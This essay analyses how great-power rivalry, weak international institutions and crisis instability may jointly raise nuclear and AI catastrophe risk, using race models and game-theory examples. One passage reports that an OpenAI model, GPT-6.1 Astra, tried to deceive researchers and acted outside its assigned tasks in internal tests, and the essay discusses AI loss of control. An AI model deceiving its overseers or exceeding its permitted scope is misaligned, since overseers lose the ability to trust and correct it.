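# Shared root causes of nuclear and AI catastrophe and the correlation between them

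## The two risks and the ways they can be linked

Nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could both seriously harm people all over the world. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, with different experts and remedies for each. But some trace both to the same political conditions: rivalry between the most powerful states, international institutions too weak to restrain them, and crises in which waiting is dangerous for both sides. If they are right, easing one of those conditions would make both catastrophes less likely.

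The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) presents a prominent version of this view. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin in 1945. Its Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock every year, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the board set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before, mainly because Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had, the board wrote, become more aggressive and nationalistic. It said this had led to a "winner-takes-all great power competition" that undermined the cooperation needed against nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology, AI and other dangers.

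On nuclear weapons, the board pointed to China's growing arsenal, new delivery systems in all three countries, and the approaching expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia deploy. On AI, it noted that the same three countries were building AI into their armed forces and that the Trump administration had revoked an earlier order on AI safety. These were judgements, since the clock's hands do not represent a probability and the board gave no figure for how much of either danger comes from competition. One could also accept only half of the claim. Competition may well make nuclear war more likely but have little to do with the danger from AI, because an AI system could escape control even in a friendly world if its makers had never learned how to control it.

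### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* notes that "global catastrophe" has no precise threshold, and only some of the events it covers would end in extinction. The Black Death shows how severe a catastrophe can be without being existential, since Europe recovered from it. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and between 5 and 14 per cent of the people then alive, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in a 2020 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential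 futures*.

A nuclear catastrophe is a war in which nuclear weapons do damage on a worldwide scale, so a single bomb on one city would not count. Blast and fire would mainly harm the countries at war. The rest of the world would suffer mostly from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate, and from the famine that followed. Experts differ on whether such a war could be existential. Brian Tse (2018), in the talk *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, names nuclear winter and mass starvation as a possible way a war could cause extinction, but says nobody understands the climatic effects very well. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction, and of no solid account of how one could permanently end civilisation, but he expects the arsenals to grow. In most cases, then, a nuclear catastrophe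 would be a global catastrophe with a small chance of being existential.

The term AI catastrophe covers three different events. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct them. The second is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentions the AI-aided design of new pathogens, and Ord explains that wider access matters even if almost nobody wants to start a plague, because the more people are able to start one, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. The third is AI-driven war, in which AI systems start a conflict or escalate it further than any government intended, for example by raising a false alarm or by acting faster than commanders can follow.

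An AI-driven war could also be a nuclear war, and counting it as both kinds of catastrophe would make the two risks look more closely related than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates the problem with darts. If region A of a dartboard lies inside region B, every hit on A is also a hit on B, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Counting every nuclear war only as a nuclear catastrophe, whatever started it, keeps the risks distinct. If AI helped start the war, that is a direct link, meaning an effect of one catastrophe, or of the technology behind it, on the probability of the other. An AI-driven war counts as an AI catastrophe only if other weapons cause its worldwide damage.

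### Risk factors and shared causes

A risk factor raises the probability of catastrophes without being one itself. Tse compares conflict between great powers to smoking, which can kill in many ways, such as by causing lung cancer. Great-power conflict could likewise lead to extinction in many ways. A great power is a state with global interests and the military strength to defend them against rivals. Tse counts five: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. These states hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council and are the only ones formally recognized as nuclear powers.

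In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall without it. The risk due to great-power war, for example, is the amount by which the total would fall if such a war were ruled out for the next century. This amount can be compared directly with the risk from asteroids or pandemics. Most work in the field instead divides the total by hazard, counting AI and nuclear war separately. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises this practice because ranking hazards by size makes sense only if each is nearly independent of the rest.

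A cause's attributable share is the part of a risk that would vanish if the cause did. These shares need not add up to one. For example, a smoker who also worked with asbestos may die of a cancer that he would have escaped if he hadn't smoked, or if he hadn't worked with asbestos, so his death counts toward both shares. Ord's buttons overlap in the same way, so pressing one leaves less risk for the next to remove.

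A shared cause is a condition whose removal would change the probability of both catastrophes. One can test a candidate by imagining it gone, with everything else unchanged, and estimating each risk again. Testing rivalry this way requires a definite alternative. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and neither fears an attack by the other, so one could ask how large the two risks would be if the United States, China and Russia had the same kind of relationship. The answer would differ from the one for Ord's button, which removes great-power war and therefore, by definition, the largest nuclear wars. The Bulletin's board complained of rivalry, which can last for decades without a war.

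The same test rules out mere symptoms. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fall in the barometer often comes before a storm, but propping up the mercury wouldn't prevent the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hostile speeches by national leaders might accompany higher nuclear and AI risk in the same way, in which case softer speeches would change neither risk.

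### Correlation and joint probability

The joint probability, j, is the probability that both catastrophes happen. If they were independent, j would be the product of their separate probabilities. Correlation is how far j is above that product (positive) or below it (negative).

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher after whom the common cause principle takes its name, illustrated it with a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the food is bad on one night in ten. After bad food each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling seriously ill, and on other nights a 10 per cent chance. Over 1,000 nights the expected figures are these:

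| | Leading lady ill | Leading lady well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading man ill** | 73 | 97 | 170 |
| **Leading man well** | 97 | 733 | 830 |
| **Total** | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Each actor is ill on 170 nights, or 17 per cent of them. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 29 nights. They are both ill on 73, so j is 7.3 per cent and the correlation is positive. On a night when he is ill, the chance that she is ill too rises from 17 to 43 per cent.

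The surplus comes entirely from the restaurants. Both actors fall ill on 64 of the 100 nights with bad food, as expected from two independent chances of 80 per cent, and on 9 of the other 900 nights. If the troupe found somewhere safe to eat, each actor's risk would drop from 17 to 10 per cent, so about 41 per cent of the original risk is attributable to bad food. The probability that both fall ill would drop proportionally more, from 7.3 to 1 per cent. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was bad is 88 per cent.

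Neither a nuclear nor an AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can count how often they coincide. Reichenbach reasoned from a correlation back to a cause, but here analysts have to infer the correlation from causes they can study. The result then depends heavily on their assumptions. For example, *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) calculates the probability that a pressure tank fails from the probabilities of the events that lead to failure, and the answer changes greatly with the assumed dependence between those events.

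Ord is wary of arguments that rest on two disasters striking together. He points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that two independent events with a chance of 1 in 100 each will coincide with a chance of only 1 in 10,000, so a "double catastrophe" adds little to the total risk unless there is a real correlation between the two. His objection does not apply to shared causes as such, because a cause that raises both risks would be worth addressing even if the two disasters never happened together.

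### Four kinds of link

Two risks can be correlated because they share a cause, one event causes the other, one event prevents the other, or the same uncertainty affects someone's estimates of both. Each of these links calls for a different kind of action.

A shared-cause action weakens a shared cause and so changes both risks. The troupe's food is a shared cause, so changing restaurants is an action of this kind. A separate action lowers one risk and leaves the other unchanged, as when only the leading lady brings her own supper, which lowers her risk but not his. If the Bulletin's board is right about competition, a lasting settlement between Washington and Beijing would be a shared-cause action, whereas a better method of controlling AI systems would be a separate one.

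If one event causes the other, preventing the first also reduces the risk of the second, but not the reverse. Breaking the link between them reduces only the risk of the second. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposes something like this when it urges the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for AI in nuclear command and control. AI systems would still make mistakes, but fewer of those mistakes could start a nuclear war. The chain can also have more steps. *Compound existential risk*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's online EA Forum, describes how climate change might raise international tensions and thereby set off a race to build AI.

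One catastrophe can also prevent the other, which makes the correlation negative. A patient who dies of cancer cannot afterwards have a heart attack. Medical statisticians call these competing risks, and *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* warns that the rate of heart disease in a trial depends partly on how many patients die of something else first. A cure for cancer would save fewer lives than the number of cancers it cured, because it would leave more people alive to have heart attacks, and heart medicine would become more useful. Human extinction is the extreme case, because it can happen only once and a second catastrophe would add nothing to the loss. A nuclear war that people survived might only postpone an AI catastrophe, by wrecking the factories that make advanced chips.

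Shared uncertainty lies in the person making the estimates, not in the world. If a mechanic inspects two used cars for a buyer and passes both, and one breaks down within a week, the buyer has good reason to worry about the other. The cars don't affect each other, but the mechanic may be careless. Reactor engineers call this the state of knowledge correlation (SOKC). *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that analysts may take the failure rates of similar components from the same data source, which makes their estimates correlated.

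A shared assumption can link estimates of the two risks. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which Toby Ord wrote with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, considers a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. The overall risk also includes the chance that the reasoning has a hidden flaw, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case, and this addition can easily be much larger than the original figure. If someone's estimates of nuclear risk and AI risk both depend on the assumption that leaders act cautiously under pressure, and that assumption is wrong, both estimates are too low.

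If two risks are correlated only because an analyst is ignorant about both, the remedy is better evidence. That improves the estimate but makes no one safer until somebody acts on it. Ord draws this distinction with climate change. Efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk itself. Research narrowed the likely warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which showed that the worst outcomes had been less likely all along. By the same reasoning, peace between the great powers would not reduce a correlation that came only from an analyst's ignorance.

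All four kinds of link can exist at once. Prevention affects the correlation in the opposite direction from the other three and can offset them, so a correlation close to zero would not show that the two risks are unrelated.

### Three candidate causes

The Bulletin's board put great-power rivalry first among the candidate root causes. Rivalry works largely through the security dilemma, in which the measures one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so both arm. Weak international institutions leave rivals with a commitment problem, in which they cannot make a lasting bargain because either may later gain by breaking it. Crises are dangerous when each side gains by acting before the other, which is called crisis instability.

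These conditions reinforce one another. Rivals are reluctant to give an institution power over themselves, and without strong institutions they find it harder to defuse a crisis. The three attributable shares are therefore bound to overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, events with two common causes remain correlated through one cause even after an analyst has allowed for the other. Ending rivalry would not make nuclear risk and AI risk independent as long as institutions stayed weak.

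## How great-power rivalry raises both risks

Because of the security dilemma, two governments that each want only safety can still end up arming against each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces this to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce promises between them. A householder who bars the windows alarms only burglars, but states have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. Germany built a fleet of its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German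 fleet was a weapon against Britain, but adds that the British often overlooked how exposed Germany already was to their own fleet.

The dilemma is worst when a state could not survive trusting a rival that then cheated. Such a state has to arm at the first ambiguous sign, while one with a margin of safety can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, as people do about AI today.

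Nuclear deterrence should make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind its rival. If both sides can still retaliate after a surprise attack, another hundred warheads would gain either side little, and neither has to match the other's every move. Jervis counts mutual deterrence among the conditions that ease the security dilemma. The dilemma worsens again when one side begins to doubt that its weapons would survive an attack or get past the other's defences.

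### Arsenals and war plans

Such doubts help to explain how China's nuclear forces are changing. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023) found from Chinese-language debates that Chinese strategists increasingly believe America's non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. The strategists had also become more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a war, because the regional balance of conventional forces had shifted and the United States had developed lower-yield nuclear weapons. China has responded by protecting its ability to retaliate, partly with cyber weapons, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons that can target American missile defences. Fravel and colleagues found only limited evidence that China's nuclear strategy had changed, but American commanders cannot assume it is unchanged, because a weapon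 that disables missile defences would be as useful in a first strike as in retaliation.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads and says that its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 600, with more in production. Even if China passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as the United States or Russia has now. The United States has still reacted strongly. Noury (2025), in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reports that the Pentagon called the wider Chinese military build-up "historic". According to SIPRI, American advocates of nuclear weapons want to respond to China by putting more warheads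 on existing launchers, reactivating empty launchers and adding new shorter-range weapons. The Trump administration also plans a missile-defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, although missile defence was one of Chinese strategists' original worries. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the great powers' efforts to protect themselves leave everyone feeling less secure.

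Larger arsenals would mainly make a nuclear war more destructive, since more cities could burn. The likelihood of war depends more on war plans, including how many weapons are ready to fire. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China and India may now also occasionally keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to keep more of them ready, which leaves less time to discover that a warning was false.

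China's build-up may have more to do with politics than with fear for its missiles. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, distinguishes technical drivers from political ones and reports that Chinese officials are saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues. Both explanations involve rivalry, but they suggest different remedies. Limits on missile defence might ease a technical problem, but if the problem is political, they would achieve little until relations improved.

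Somewhat better relations have not been enough so far to remove the nuclear risks of rivalry. In November 2026, nine months after New START expired, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen to discuss those risks. Xi said that relations with the United States had been "generally stable and improved" under Trump. Yet *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three leaders reached only modest agreements, and notes that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. One meeting proves little, but it suggests that the effects of rivalry can persist after relations improve, because the existing imbalance in warheads is itself an obstacle to a treaty.

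### Haste in AI development

The security dilemma applies to AI if leaders believe that being first matters enough. The competition is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and for superintelligence, which would be far more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to take over the world. A government that believed this would expect to lose its independence if it came second, which is the worst loss in Jervis's analysis, so it would hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that careful development takes time, so a government in a hurry gives up some safety for speed, and its haste makes its opponents more likely to hurry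 too.

Unlike a nuclear warhead, which does no worldwide damage until somebody fires it, an AI system might escape control while its makers are still developing it. An AI race could therefore end in catastrophe without either side attacking the other.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e*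 = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, the largest possible advantage in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. It is easiest to find when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all equally careful, and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and a rival's success leaves the team *e* worse off than its own would. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the extra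 risk ε of disaster if it wins lowers its expected payoff by about ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Doubling the enmity has exactly the same effect on this probability as doubling the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

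| | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| **Every team knows everyone's** | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The percentages mean little because μ = 1 is an arbitrary choice, but the directions of the effects are more informative. More enmity always raises the risk, whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

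The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is only just ahead takes less care than one that is far ahead.

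The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some safety research might make AI more useful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hits every team equally. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. But Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials in an AI race might reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing was worse than risking nuclear war.

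The teams in the model also choose only once, whereas real competitors can watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. They write that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point at which more progress would not be worth the danger even to a firm that expected its rival to stand still. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it and stop as well. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. When each firm thinks it likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

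This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two papers consider different information. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms know whether their rivals have stopped. An inspection agreement that revealed only whether firms had stopped could reduce the danger without showing anyone how close the race was. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire for a while, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

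### A worked race

A race in which two sides each choose to be careful or to rush shows where enmity starts to matter. The figures are illustrative. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, winning is worth 1, losing 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and disaster 0. The probability of disaster is 5 per cent if both sides are careful, 20 per cent if one rushes and 30 per cent if both do. If only one side rushes, it wins 80 per cent of the races that don't end in disaster. Otherwise each side wins half of them.

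At *e* = 0.6, for example, losing is worth 0.4. If both sides are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.665. The other values follow in the same way:

| One side's choice | Rival's choice | Chance of disaster | Value at *e* = 0.2 | Value at *e* = 0.4 | Value at *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.855 | 0.760 | 0.665 |
| Rush | Careful | 20% | 0.768 | 0.736 | 0.704 |
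| Careful | Rush | 20% | 0.672 | 0.544 | 0.416 |
| Rush | Rush | 30% | 0.630 | 0.560 | 0.490 |

At *e* = 0.2, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. At *e* = 0.6, rushing is always the better choice, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: both rush, and each ends up with 0.49 instead of the 0.665 it would have received if both had taken care. Technology and skill are the same in both cases, so higher enmity alone raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 30 per cent, though the original 5 per cent would remain even between friends.

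At *e* = 0.4, each side does best by doing whatever its rival does. Jervis compares this to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit, but goes after the rabbit if he expects the others to. With these figures, the situation is a stag hunt when enmity is between about 0.34 and 0.48. Within that range, reassurance could be enough to keep both sides careful. Above it, a careful side would be tempted to rush even if it trusted its rival completely, so the two would need an enforceable agreement or less enmity.

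Care would also be the better choice again at *e* = 0.6, whatever the rival did, if both sides feared disaster more and valued it at −1 instead of 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe is. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends heavily on how much one side can reduce the risk by holding back alone. In the worked race, doing so reduces the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent. If the rival's project were just as likely to cause a disaster either way, holding back would only mean losing, however bad the catastrophe. Leaders also have to believe in the danger before it can deter them, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers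 are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or help to create an AI that nobody controls. Defeat is the most obvious danger, since at most one side can win and it may not be the United States. In the worked example, if both sides rush, neither gains an edge over the other, and each one's chance of winning falls from 47.5 to 35 per cent because more races end in disaster.

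An AI race would raise the danger of war partly by bringing AI into armed forces sooner and leaving commanders less time to decide in a crisis. It might also encourage governments to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, both sides might go to war expecting to win. A side that feared it was about to fall behind for good might also consider attacking the other's AI project. Rivalry thus raises nuclear risk through both the nuclear arsenals and the AI race, and better relations could reduce the risk from each.

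Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other dangers. A race would leave less time, money and staff for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Secrecy would hinder public debate, and American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together on safety. Developers are also likely to disagree about what is safe. If each decides for itself, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

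Some people see the same danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should do so because a healthy lead would give it time to work on safety later. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since the leader in it takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But the model assigns the lead by chance, whereas a real country would have to hurry to get one, and its rival would probably respond. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China to accept American superiority without starting a war, and the US government to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants this.

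### Conduct in 2025 and 2026

American leaders talk as if they were in a race. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration has also cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. This is more telling than the slogans because it is a case of rivalry affecting a decision about safety. But the same administration has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with trying to beat China.

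China's conduct is harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in policies that favour it. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a project that a government might want to keep secret. However, those who say the race is already under way should bear the burden of proof, since their claim could help to start one.

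Company leaders say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant it, their companies are in something like the stag hunt at *e* = 0.4. But a company gives up nothing by promising a pause that depends on everyone else, so these remarks are much weaker evidence than a decision to hold something back.

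Competition doesn't always stop a company from being cautious. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had fallen short on safety, the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

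OpenAI's decision to withhold a model doesn't show that competition has no effect. The company had launched three others that month, so withholding a fourth was easier than it would have been for a company with nothing new to sell. Customers also have little use for a model that deceives them, so commercial interest and safety may have favoured the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted badly and whose dangers they couldn't see. OpenAI had also already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to sell it. If the main danger lies in developing such systems, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, cancelling a release removes only part of the danger.

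### Is it an arms race?

Rendall and colleagues cite *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 *Time* article by the AI researcher Katja Grace, for the point that AI itself might win and every human competitor lose. An arms race in the usual sense has a winner, or at least a side that would have been worse off had it not armed. If rushing is more likely to destroy a country than to protect it, the comparison is misleading, and it could do harm by persuading leaders that they have no choice but to rush. In the worked race, the phrase "arms race" fits at *e* = 0.6, where rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It doesn't fit at *e* = 0.2, and at *e* = 0.4 it could be self-fulfilling, because a side that expects its rival to rush should rush as well.

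The size of *e* depends largely on how much the winner would gain. Rendall and colleagues cite two sceptics, the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argue that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, which would slow their effects. Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents against a superintelligent opponent, and others think that spies would soon erode any lead. If they are right, a country could come second and remain safe, and the security dilemma over AI would be much milder than the one over the hydrogen bomb seemed to be. This is a strong objection, but it reduces the danger only if leaders believe it, because they act on the advantage they expect.

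Even if China is not racing, one side rushing alone would still raise the chance of disaster, from 5 to 20 per cent in the worked race. At *e* = 0.4, its rival would then do better to rush too, which would raise the chance to 30 per cent. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold. If the race rests on a misunderstanding, though, accurate information about the other side's plans might prevent it without any settlement of the wider conflict.

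Rivalry also has benefits. During the Cold War the United States developed permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and shared information about them with the Soviet Union. It had good reason to share, since a stolen Soviet weapon could have endangered Americans. Likewise, no country would want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. When governments choose different rules, they need not all make the same mistake, and they can copy whatever works best. But these benefits depend on openness, and racing encourages secrecy. Having different rules also gives little protection against an AI that escapes control, because the country with the weakest precautions could endanger all the others.

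Much of the AI race takes place within one country, which is a more serious difficulty for the claim that great-power rivalry is a shared cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind's parent company are all American. They compete for customers, and would continue to do so even if the United States and China became friendly. This commercial competition raises AI risk without raising nuclear risk, so ending great-power rivalry would remove only some of the haste.

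Yet the two kinds of competition are connected. A government can use its laws to restrain companies but not a foreign power, and the fear of falling behind China is one argument against restraining them. Better relations would weaken that argument, but they would make AI safer only if the government then regulated the companies or the companies became more cautious on their own. Better relations would affect nuclear risk more directly, because governments own the weapons and write the war plans.

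## How weak international institutions raise both risks

Better relations would give rivals less reason to arm or hurry, but a strong institution could restrain them even while they remained rivals. It would need to tell each side what the other was doing (verification), penalize broken promises (enforcement) and provide a place to bargain.

In the worked race at *e* = 0.4, each side prefers to be careful as long as its rival is, so a meeting place and reliable information might be enough to keep both careful. At *e* = 0.6, a side with a careful rival can gain 0.039 by rushing, since rushing is worth 0.704 and care 0.665. An agreement to be careful will hold only if a cheat expects to lose more than that. If an institution could impose a penalty worth 0.1, again an illustrative figure, it would deter cheating only if the chance of detection were above 39 per cent. If each side expected the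 other to cheat anyway, the gain from rushing would be 0.074 and the chance of detection would have to be above 74 per cent. Deterrence therefore requires both a way to detect cheating and a penalty for it.

### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that gives them roughly what they could expect from fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) shows that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. He finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it: they hide what they know, or they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

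The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates the problem of hidden information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not simply tell the Russians. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Neutral inspectors can make information more credible, but revealing it is still dangerous.

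Fearon explains the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. People often keep promises because they will have to deal with each other again, but here the victim of a broken promise would be dead and unable to retaliate.

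The same problem can cause a war when one state is growing stronger. Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield 1 this year and a total of 9 over all later years, and a war would cost each of them 1. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent from next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it could later expect only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 from fighting, so its rival will need to leave it only that much. Even if the rival gives it all of this year's yield, waiting is worth only 1.8. Both would be better off with a permanent division of 6.5 to 3.5, since the rising state can expect only 2 from a war now. But the rising state cannot commit itself to accepting 3.5 once it is strong enough to demand more.

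The declining state in this example fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. Reassurance can help in Jervis's security dilemma, but it would not help here because neither side has misjudged the other. Only a guarantor of the bargain or a slower shift in power would remove the reason for war. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things rivals cannot divide are also commitment problems.

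AI could cause a shift of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The leading state might promise to share the benefits, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. However, the argument requires a large and rapid change in military power, which superintelligence might not bring if procurement and production slowed its effects.

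### One gap behind many dangers

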